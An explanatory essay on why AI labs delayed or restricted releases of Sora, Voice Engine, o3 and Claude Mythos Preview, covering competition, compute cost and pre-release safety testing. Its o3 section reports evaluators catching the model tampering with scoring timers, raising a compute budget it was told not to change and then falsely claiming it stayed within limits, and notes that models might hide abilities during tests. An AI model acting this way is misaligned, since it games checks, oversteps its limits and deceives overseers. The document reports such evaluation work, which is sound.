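Competition is probably a better explanation for why OpenAI did not wait longer. By March 2023, Google had announced Bard and Anthropic was ready to launch Claude. Microsoft was already offering GPT-4 through Bing, so delaying OpenAI's own product would no longer have kept the model's abilities from the public and would have left Microsoft to sell them.

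OpenAI also had less to gain from further private testing. It had trained GPT-4 partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, so it had a practical reason to value feedback from a large audience. A few dozen experts could look for rare and serious dangers, but they could not make all the ordinary mistakes, odd requests and attempts at trickery that millions of users would.

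## Sora, and earlier image and voice generators kept to small groups

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI announced Sora, a model that turns a written description into a video of up to a minute. It published sample clips, but the public could not make their own until 9 December. OpenAI had also restricted access to an image generator, DALL·E 2, and a voice generator, Voice Engine. With all three, one of its main worries was convincing fakes of real people.

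### DALL·E 2 and its rivals

OpenAI gave about 200 outside artists, researchers and other trusted users access to DALL·E 2 in April 2022. In May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), it started admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced on 20 July that the company would invite a million people over the following weeks. OpenAI removed the waiting list on 28 September, when more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day.

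During those months, OpenAI blocked uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and it made its filters more accurate. If a user asked for a picture of a CEO without specifying race or gender, the system now varied the people it showed. OpenAI said that lessons from real users had made wider access possible (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022).

OpenAI was also losing its lead. VentureBeat pointed out that a rival image generator, Midjourney, had opened to the public in mid-July, and that the start-up Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, dated that release to 22 August, 37 days before OpenAI ended its waiting list. Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download Stable Diffusion and run it at home. Stability AI included a safety classifier but noted in *Stable Diffusion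 Public Release* that users could readily adjust its settings. From then on, OpenAI's waiting list did little to keep image generation away from people who wanted to misuse it.

Stable Diffusion's release may have led OpenAI to drop the DALL-E 2 waitlist, but OpenAI had already sped up admissions in July. Its plan that month to admit a million people would have taken about 19 years at the earlier pace of 1,000 a week. Midjourney's opening a few days before may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI had also had three months to improve its safeguards. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

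Google took longer to release its image generator, Imagen, although human raters in tests preferred its pictures to DALL·E 2's. Google Research's *Imagen* paper said that the researchers would not release the code or a public demo. Part of the training data contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Early checks also suggested that Imagen favoured lighter skin tones and showed people in different jobs according to Western gender stereotypes. OpenAI had a similar problem with DALL·E 2, but tried to correct it while people were using the product.

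TechYes (2022) reported in November that Google was adding Imagen to AI Test Kitchen, the app it had used to let people try LaMDA, but only for extremely limited requests. One demo drew imaginary cities. Meta also had an unreleased image generator. According to a Washington Post article quoted on Slashdot, both companies said their models weren't ready for the public, while start-ups went ahead with releases.

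### Voice Engine

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. Given some text and a 15-second recording of a person speaking, the model reads the text aloud in that person's voice. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the company began showing the technology to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023. OpenAI announced the model publicly on 29 March 2024.

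Voice Engine had powered ChatGPT's voice mode since September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers since November, using preset voices based on professional actors. OpenAI was therefore already selling the model and withholding only its ability to copy a voice the customer supplied.

OpenAI had planned to offer its voice generator to as many as 100 developers, but cut the number to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, educators and others, The Japan Times (2024) reported. According to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), partners needed the speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and could not let their own users create voices. Doctors at one partner, the health system Lifespan, used a recording from a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech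 because of a brain tumour.

OpenAI cited the risk of misuse in an election year as a reason for caution. Fortune (2024) noted that thousands of New Hampshire voters had recently received calls faking President Biden's voice, and that several start-ups already sold voice cloning, so OpenAI could not keep the technique from fraudsters by withholding its own version. OpenAI could still warn people, and it urged an end to voice authentication for access to bank accounts.

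More than a year later, BGR found that only a short list of partners could use Voice Engine. The Decoder thought newer models based on GPT-4o had replaced it, but developers using those were also limited to preset voices. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices, but only for business customers that OpenAI considered eligible.

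This was still the case in late October 2026. OpenAI lets any developer using its API create a new voice from a written description, but developers need approval to copy a voice from a recording. The speaker must also record a set sentence giving consent, and the voice in that recording must match the sample. In 2024, OpenAI said any wide release should have a similar safeguard. Its competitor xAI advertises voice cloning from a few seconds of audio.

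### What OpenAI showed in February 2024

OpenAI said it was sharing its research on Sora early to get feedback from outsiders and to give the public a sense of what AI would soon be able to do. It gave red-teamers and some artists, designers and filmmakers access to the model.

Fortune (2024) judged Sora's clips better than anything from competitors such as Runway, a start-up whose tools Hollywood was already using. Runway's chief executive responded on social media with "Game on" on the day of the announcement (Fortune, 2024).

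The clips OpenAI released were unedited but not necessarily typical. Patrick Cederberg, a filmmaker with early access, had to generate hundreds of clips to get a usable one, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora reportedly gets an upgrade*. Characters and objects changed mid-video, and the physics was often wrong. OpenAI had been fairly open about such faults. It published several failed clips, including one of archaeologists digging up a plastic chair that did not keep its shape, and warned that someone in a video might bite a biscuit without leaving a mark.

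The public could see how good Sora was at its best, but could not tell how often it was that good or what each attempt cost.

### Why it took ten months

In October, a Reddit user asked OpenAI whether computing power or safety was delaying Sora, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*. Kevin Weil, the company's product chief, replied that OpenAI had to "perfect the model", get "safety/impersonation/other things right", and find more computing power. In the same session, Altman said the company faced "hard decisions" about how to divide its computing power among many ideas.

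The cost of running Sora was a serious problem from the start. Sora begins with a video that looks like static and removes the static over many steps, working on many frames together so that a person who passes behind a tree looks the same on the other side. This takes far more computing than generating a paragraph of text. In March Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Sora would come out "definitely this year" but was still "much, much more expensive" to run than the company's other systems.

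The February model took more than ten minutes to make a one-minute clip, according to a TechCrunch article that relied on The Information and was reposted by Awesome Capital (2024). At ten minutes a clip, one set of chips running nonstop could make 144 clips a day. OpenAI would have needed about 7,000 such sets to give a million subscribers one clip a day, and Cederberg's experience suggests that people would have wanted many more than one each.

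OpenAI therefore built a faster version, Sora Turbo, which it sold in December. KrASIA described a live demonstration in which Sora Turbo made four 10-second clips at once in 72 seconds, or 1.8 seconds of waiting per second of video, compared with 10 for the older model. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the demonstration didn't show how many chips Sora Turbo used. If each clip had its own set of chips, the wait was 7.2 seconds per second of video, only slightly better than before.

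OpenAI never publicly released the Sora model it announced in February, so that model's withholding interval has no end date, as with Google's Meena. The 298-day interval for Sora runs from that announcement to the release of a later model, which made clips of at most 20 seconds.

OpenAI emphasized safety more at some times than at others. In early September, it told CNBC that Sora was still a research project because of continuing discussions with policymakers. Sora launched in December, five weeks after the US presidential election. Faked videos of the candidates would have been most damaging around the election. Weil did not mention it in his answer, but OpenAI had cited an election as a reason for restricting Voice Engine.

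### Red-teaming and the rules at launch

OpenAI had outsiders test a version of Sora without safeguards in early 2024. They tested the product itself from September to December. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) names 20 individual testers and one company, Scale AI, but does not give the total number of testers. The testers worked in nine countries and tested more than 15,000 generations.

Testers found that requests with a medical, science-fiction or fantasy setting could get past Sora's filters on sexual content, and OpenAI added protections against this. Testers also learned to take the most worrying clip Sora would produce and use its editing tools to turn it into something they could not have got with a single request. Their work exposed gaps in the checks on uploaded pictures and videos, and OpenAI tightened those checks before the launch.

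The early artists, more than 300 people in over 60 countries, made more than 500,000 requests to Sora over nine months, about 33 times the number of generations in the red-teaming. Artists complained that the visible watermark, one of Sora's safeguards, interfered with their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without it. The files still carried hidden data about their origin, but such data is easy to remove.

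The finished system blocked 97.6% of prompts that broke the rules on nudity and suggestive content, in tests using about 200 prompts per category. Another filter recognised 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images of children. OpenAI did not publish the same scores for an earlier version, so these results don't show how much the wait improved Sora.

OpenAI launched Sora with several restrictions:

- Users had to be 18 or over.
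- Only a small group of testers could upload pictures or videos of people, and they could not upload images of minors.
- The system rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures and to avoid copying the style of living artists.
- Videos carried a visible watermark by default.

The limit on uploads was the most important of these for preventing impersonation. OpenAI had also blocked realistic faces in DALL·E 2 and had refused to let most customers supply a voice to copy. In each case it could offer the product without the feature that made it easiest to fake a particular person. That makes it harder to argue that the risk of impersonation alone required keeping all of Sora private for ten months.

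The timing of the tests also suggests that cost and quality influenced the release date more than safety did. Red-teaming of the product occupied only about the last three months before release. OpenAI could hardly have started it much sooner, because it was still building a version cheap enough to sell. Even that version was expensive to run. OpenAI limited subscribers on its standard plan to 50 low-resolution videos a month and said it was still trying to make the technology affordable (*Sora is here*, 2024). A plan costing ten times as much allowed 500 (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

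### The artists who let the public in

On 26 November 2024, 13 days before Sora's launch, a group of early testers used their own access to let anyone send it requests through a page they built on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Digital Trends reported that the page stayed up for about three hours.

The group called themselves "Sora PR Puppets". Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that they accused OpenAI of "art washing", meaning using artists to persuade people that Sora was good for art. They objected to testing a product without pay for a company worth $157 billion, and said OpenAI insisted on approving everything they made. More than 600 artists signed their open letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). OpenAI counted just over 300 early users, so many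 of the signatories had presumably never used Sora.

OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had taken part voluntarily, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. But it required them to keep details confidential, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The company suspended access for all its early users, including those who weren't involved in the protest.

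The protesters never had Sora's weights, so OpenAI could end the episode by cutting off their access. But the protest exposed a weakness in limited access. OpenAI needed outsiders to improve Sora and show what it could do, and the more it admitted, the more likely some were to object to the terms.

One person who tried the page thought the model looked like an optimised version that could make 10-second high-definition clips. That description fits the faster model OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI released Sora as part of a planned series of December announcements, so the protest doesn't appear to have brought the launch forward.

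### The competition by December

When OpenAI announced Sora, Runway was the best-known company selling AI video. By the time subscribers could use Sora, they had many other choices.

| Video generator | Developer | Opened to the public in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dream Machine | Luma AI, US | June |
| Kling | Kuaishou, China | June in China, July elsewhere |
| Gen-3 Alpha | Runway, US | July, to paying users |
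| Vidu | Shengshu, China | July |
| Jimeng AI | ByteDance, China | August, as a mobile app in China |
| Video-01 | MiniMax, China | End of August |

These products had many of the same faults as Sora, including bad physics, but people could use them. Reviewers in December were also judging Sora by its ordinary output, whereas in February they had seen only clips chosen by OpenAI. Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer with early access, liked its landscapes and stylised animation but found its movement and physics poor. OpenAI admitted in its launch post that Sora often got physics wrong and had trouble with complex actions. A week later Google announced Veo 2 and reported that human raters preferred its videos to those from Sora Turbo, a result in which Google had an obvious interest. Few people would have expected such a comparison in February.

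Competition does not seem to have rushed OpenAI into releasing Sora the way it had rushed Google into releasing Bard. OpenAI waited about six months after Dream Machine and Kling appeared, even though both were attracting users who might have chosen Sora. A company with a finished product and only mild doubts about its safety would probably have launched sooner, so the delay is further evidence that Sora wasn't ready.

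The early announcement may also have helped OpenAI's competitors. In February, OpenAI published a technical report that described Sora's general design, though not in enough detail to copy it exactly. Investors and engineers could see from the clips that minute-long videos were possible, which gave rivals a target ten months before OpenAI had anything to sell. Some of those rivals were already working on video, though, and nobody has shown that the announcement sped them up.

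### The withdrawal in 2026

OpenAI released a better model, Sora 2, in the autumn of 2025, with a social media app for sharing AI videos. Although users needed an invitation, the app had 100,000 downloads on its first day and reportedly reached a million faster than ChatGPT had. By January 2026 it had fallen out of the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the US, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026).

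On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The decision looks sudden, because the company had expanded the service for developers on 12 March and added a video editor on 19 March (TechInformed, 2026). The website and app closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the developer service.

OpenAI attributed the closure to its need to focus and to rising demand for computing power. It told Engadget that the research team would keep working on simulating the physical world to help develop robots (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (Axios, 2026) described Sora as energy-hungry and unprofitable, and expected such products to be cut first before a possible stock market listing. OpenAI also dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT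 and wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney (Field, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, 2026).

The public waited 298 days for Sora, which was then available for 503 days. The expense that Murati described in March 2024 was still a problem two years later, even after OpenAI had developed a faster model and a second generation. OpenAI had dealt with it well enough to launch Sora, but the product still used too many chips to keep running when other products needed them.

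The February announcement was worth little as a promise of a product, but it was more useful as a warning. It gave the public ten months' notice that realistic AI video was coming from OpenAI, and about four months' notice before other companies started offering similar tools. The warning remained accurate after Sora closed, because people who wanted to fake a video could use a competitor.

When it launched Sora 2, OpenAI described the February 2024 model as in many ways "the GPT‑1 moment for video", comparing it to the small language model that came before GPT-2. That seems a fair description of an early research result, which is how OpenAI presented the model at the time, although the polished clips made it easy to mistake for a nearly finished product. Eleven days after Sora opened to users, OpenAI again announced a model before releasing it, the reasoning system o3, but this time the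 release followed in less than four months.

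## o3, shown in December 2024 and released in April 2025

OpenAI showed o3 on December 20, 2024, the last day of that month's series of daily announcements. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. A preview of its predecessor, o1, had come out three months earlier. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded the scores as they appeared on screen. o3 scored 96.7% on a US school mathematics contest, compared with 83.3% for o1, and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 78.0% for o1. Its competitive programming rating was 2,727, and o1's was 1,891.

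Two other results attracted more attention. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of one grid turning into another. o3 scored 87.5%, compared with o1's best score of 32%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, o3 solved slightly more than 25%, according to Fortune (2025), while models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini solved less than 2%.

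OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply by 10 January for early access to o3. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (Goldman, 2024) reported that nobody else could use o3 or its smaller version, o3-mini. Altman closed the broadcast by saying that o3-mini should come out around the end of January, with the full o3 "shortly after that".

### Into GPT-5 and out again

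OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, as promised, but in February Altman said that o3 would not come out as a separate product. Neowin's *OpenAI postpones GPT-5, but releasing o3 and o4-mini soon* describes the new plan to build o3's abilities into GPT-5, a single model that would also do what the ordinary GPT models did.

On 4 April Altman announced another "change of plans". OpenAI would release o3 and a newer small model, o4-mini, in a couple of weeks, and GPT-5 a few months later. OpenAI released o3 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers on 16 April (OpenAI, 2025).

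The first 42 days of the 117-day wait, up to the release of o3-mini, were roughly what OpenAI had originally planned. The other 75 were much longer than "shortly after" suggests, and came mostly from the decision to fold o3 into GPT-5. If OpenAI had stuck to that decision and still released GPT-5 on 7 August, the public would have waited 230 days.

Some customers were using a version of o3 before its release in April. On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, and said it ran on a version of o3 adapted for that purpose. At first only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could use the tool, and they could not use the model for anything else.

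### A different model from the one on stage

The score of a reasoning model depends heavily on how much computing the tester uses for each question. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs ARC-AGI, has no connection with the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4. At OpenAI's direction, it tested o3 in December at two settings, one allowing 6 attempts at each puzzle and the other 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used in each test, which works out to about 56,000 per attempt in both. The second setting therefore used more computing because it made about 170 times as many attempts, not because the model thought for longer on each one. ARC Prize could only guess how the system chose among its attempts.

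The extra attempts raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%. ARC Prize estimated the cost at $26 a puzzle for the smaller budget and $4,560 for the larger one, based on the price OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, a more expensive version of o3. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

Nobody could buy the December system in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences that OpenAI had confirmed or described:

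- The released o3 was a different model from the preview.
- It could take in images as well as text.
- It had less computing available for each question.
- OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model on them directly.
- OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products.

| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 score |
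|---|---|---|
| December preview | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
| December preview | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| April release | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| April release | Low reasoning | 41% |

At medium reasoning, the released model answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would still have been only 60%. At high reasoning, the model answered only 37 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard. The *o3-pro* page in the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models later listed scores of 61% for the released o3 and 59% for o3-pro, a stronger paid model that came out in June 2025 and reasons for longer. Neither model matched the December result.

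The difference on FrontierMath was proportionally larger. On 18 April, Epoch AI, which created the test, published a score of about 10% for the released model (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). Epoch had not run the December test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used better supporting software, used more computing power on each problem, or tested on a different set of problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems, compared with 290 in Epoch's.

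The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. Ten per cent of 290 problems is 29. Even if Epoch's set included all 180 of the older problems, and all 29 that o3 solved were among them, o3 would have scored only 16% on the older set.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and had access to much of it, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and got it only ahead of the o3 announcement, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI's funding and access are a good reason to prefer Epoch's number, but both scores are rough, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

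The science questions in GPQA Diamond allow a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI's *o3* lists the released model at 82%, nearly six points below the figure OpenAI showed in December. Epoch's method doesn't seem to produce much lower scores than OpenAI's, because it gave o1 77%, only a point below OpenAI's own result.

Altman said in April that OpenAI had been able to "really improve on what we previewed for o3 in many ways" (Voice of Nigeria's *OpenAI to Launch o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Amid Strategy Shift*). That is compatible with the lower scores. The released o3 could search the web, run code and examine images while it reasoned, and it usually answered in under a minute. Zvi, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, thought it was only modestly more intelligent than earlier models and that its main strength was using tools. For most customers, tool use was worth more than a better score on grid puzzles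 that cost thousands of dollars each to solve.

As with Sora, OpenAI showed an expensive research system and later sold a cheaper and rather different one, so it would be misleading to say that it withheld a finished model for 117 days. OpenAI did have a system in December that the public lacked, and its own researchers could keep using it. But the 1,024-attempt version would not have been a sensible product to sell in January, even if OpenAI had been fully confident that it was safe.

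### How much of the wait was safety testing?

OpenAI's December invitation suggested that safety testing would fill the time before release. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) names several outside testers, including the US and British governments' AI institutes. They received early versions of o3, and some also tested the final launch candidates. One tester was METR, a non-profit that began as the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team. According to the card, METR's work took 15 days.

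METR said it tested o3 for three weeks, which matches OpenAI's figure if OpenAI was counting working days. Either way, METR's testing took up between 13% and 18% of the time between the December showing and the April release. Other outside testers may have had longer, and OpenAI's own staff presumably did, but there is no published timetable of their work.

METR estimated that o3 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the longest time for any public model it had measured. METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. One task was to make code run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer so it recorded an implausibly short time.

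Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave o3 a budget of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. o3 raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about this, the model claimed to have stayed within the original budget. METR did not think its results showed a significant risk of catastrophe, and Apollo thought it unlikely that o3's scheming would cause one.

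METR also doubted how much this kind of testing can establish, because a model might hide its abilities during a test. METR saw no sign of this in o3's answers but might not have been able to detect it from them. It argued that evaluators could give stronger assurances if they also tested models during development, which an extra month with the finished o3 would not have allowed.

Before the release, OpenAI rebuilt the data it used to teach its models to refuse dangerous requests, and trained a separate AI monitor that flagged about 99% of the conversations in a red-teaming exercise on biological threats. The released o3 refused forbidden requests about as reliably as o1, but it made things up 33% of the time when answering questions about people, compared with 16% for o1. As with most of its GPT-4 results, OpenAI compared o3 with an older model rather than with an earlier version of o3.

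### The Financial Times report

Five days before the release, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers feared OpenAI was rushing out its technology without enough safeguards. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary, eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate models, and that tests were less thorough and had fewer resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasted these short evaluations with the six months of testing for GPT-4, and reported that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

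OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR's three weeks with o3 don't disprove the report, because other testers may have had much less time, and METR worked on earlier versions of the model. OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and score, but less convincing for open-ended work, where someone has to notice that a model has done something nobody thought to test for.

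### Testing windows from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

The post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects figures published by developers and testers on how long outsiders had access to a model before its release. Its author compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked the results. The table gives most of its entries.

| Model | Release | Outside testers | Published testing window |
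|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access from four weeks before release |
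| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

On these figures, METR had more time to test o3 than o1-preview or GPT-4.5, and testing periods had already shrunk from months to days by September 2024. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, gave outside testers no more time than OpenAI did.

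The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, three months after o3 came out, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most of the serious risks it covers. METR had about a week less than that with o3. Of the later models in the table, only GPT-5 reaches 20 business days, and only when counting all the time from METR's first access to the release. A developer's own staff may have had longer, so a short window for outsiders doesn't prove that the developer fell below the code's benchmark.

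Short testing windows can limit what testers can conclude. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the model's release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

The apparent decline from months to days partly reflects a change in what people counted. The GPT-4 entry gives the start of recruitment, and the GPT-4o entry covers a broad red-teaming programme in which individual testers may have spent much less than 2.5 months. Most later entries cover a single specialist group running a defined set of tests. Many models are missing because nobody published a figure, and their testing windows could have been longer or shorter.

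The quality of a test also depends on much more than the number of days it lasts. Ten people with a nearly final model, the developer's internal results and access to the model's private reasoning could learn more in a week than two people with an early version could learn in a month. The published figures suggest only that specialist testers have usually had between a few days and three weeks since late 2024.

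### Why OpenAI released o3 in April

Altman gave three reasons for the April change of plan. OpenAI had found that it could make GPT-5 much better than it originally thought. Combining everything in one model had proved "harder than we thought". OpenAI also wanted enough computing capacity for the unprecedented demand it expected. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans* linked the last reason to recent ChatGPT outages, as millions of new users tried its image generator.

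None of these reasons was about safety. They are all reasons to delay GPT-5, and don't fully explain why OpenAI brought back o3 as a separate product, since it could have kept selling o1 and o3-mini until GPT-5 was ready.

Competition probably made that unattractive. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Epoch AI's *o3-mini* gives R1 a score of 139 on an index that combines many tests, against 141 for both o1 and o3-mini. Anyone could download a model nearly as capable as the best reasoning models OpenAI had on sale. R1 came out 31 days after the o3 announcement, so DeepSeek must have done most of the work before it saw OpenAI's results.

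In February Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also scored 141. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 144, and Epoch AI lists it as the new leader from 31 March. OpenAI had shown better results than any of these with o3 in December, but customers could not yet use it. Altman announced the return of o3 four days after Gemini took the lead. That gap is too short to conclude that Gemini caused the decision, especially since OpenAI must already have known about its difficulties with GPT-5. But with GPT-5 months away, o3 was the quickest way for OpenAI to regain the lead. It scored 147 on release, the highest of the 107 models Epoch was then tracking.

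## Claude Mythos Preview and access for defenders first, 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with no plan to offer it to the public, whereas OpenAI had announced o3 as a product it would soon sell. Mythos Preview was so good at attacking software that Anthropic wanted the makers of important programs to use it first, so they could fix flaws in those programs before criminals had a similar tool.

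Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks by then. Early signs in training suggested that it would be unusually capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours testing its behaviour before letting employees use it widely, to get some assurance that it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic had not run such a check on any earlier model. An early version passed and went into internal use on 24 February. In a separate risk report, Anthropic wrote that staff used Mythos Preview heavily for programming and generating data.

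Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of its hacking skills. Its formal safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to do so. They cover catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and AI systems that act against their developers, and Anthropic judged these risks to be low.

### From finding flaws to exploiting them

Most software contains mistakes, some of which let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. An attacker who finds such a flaw still needs a working way to use it, called an exploit, and writing one has usually taken rare expertise.

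Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, could find software flaws but hardly ever exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tested both models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The researchers also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten up-to-date programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any.

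The difference was smaller when the models only had to reproduce a known flaw from a description. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 such tasks, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

Anthropic ran the Firefox test without some of the browser's normal defences, and nearly all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, so the model had not found 181 ways to break into a real browser. It still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test.

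Mythos Preview also reduced the expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for avoiding a general release.

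The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack. Every other leading developer was pursuing the same improvements, so Anthropic expected rivals to reach the same level before long.

Carlini and colleagues thought that such models would eventually help defenders more than attackers. They pointed to fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge amounts of random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but software makers now depend on them. The researchers were more worried about the transition, when attackers could use a powerful new tool on old code that nobody had repaired. A head start would help defenders only if they could repair a lot of code in that time and no other company released a similar model first.

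### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations, including the launch partners, took part at first. They could use Mythos Preview only for security work, mostly on their own software and on open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security.

Anthropic monitored the partners for misuse but did not block their requests, because defenders often have to make the same requests as attackers. The arrangement therefore depended on choosing trustworthy partners.

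Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

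These are the best signs that the head start helped, but they are hard to total. Anthropic reported how many flaws its partners had found, but not how many they had fixed. Companies had good reason to keep the details private while their customers were still installing the fixes.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic, on national security grounds, not to broaden access to Claude Mythos Preview. About a month later, Anthropic broadened access anyway, after what it described as several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the software industry and the government.

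Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join the project. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Many of the new members worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so it had some reason to give them access first.

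The company expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need tools like this, but the expanded programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI also limited access to some of its models that April, but kept selling the ordinary versions. On 14 April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and had some extra skills. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it.

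OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the wider programme, which gave verified defenders versions of its models with fewer restrictions. The company wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This looked like a criticism of Glasswing, because Anthropic had announced a list of chosen partners a week earlier, although OpenAI didn't mention Glasswing by name.

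Two days later OpenAI took a similar approach to biology. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented a model for drug discovery and related research. At first only approved business customers in the United States could use it. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit and have their own controls against misuse. On 11 September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations in other countries, but they still needed approval. OpenAI has not made GPT-Rosalind generally available since its launch in April.

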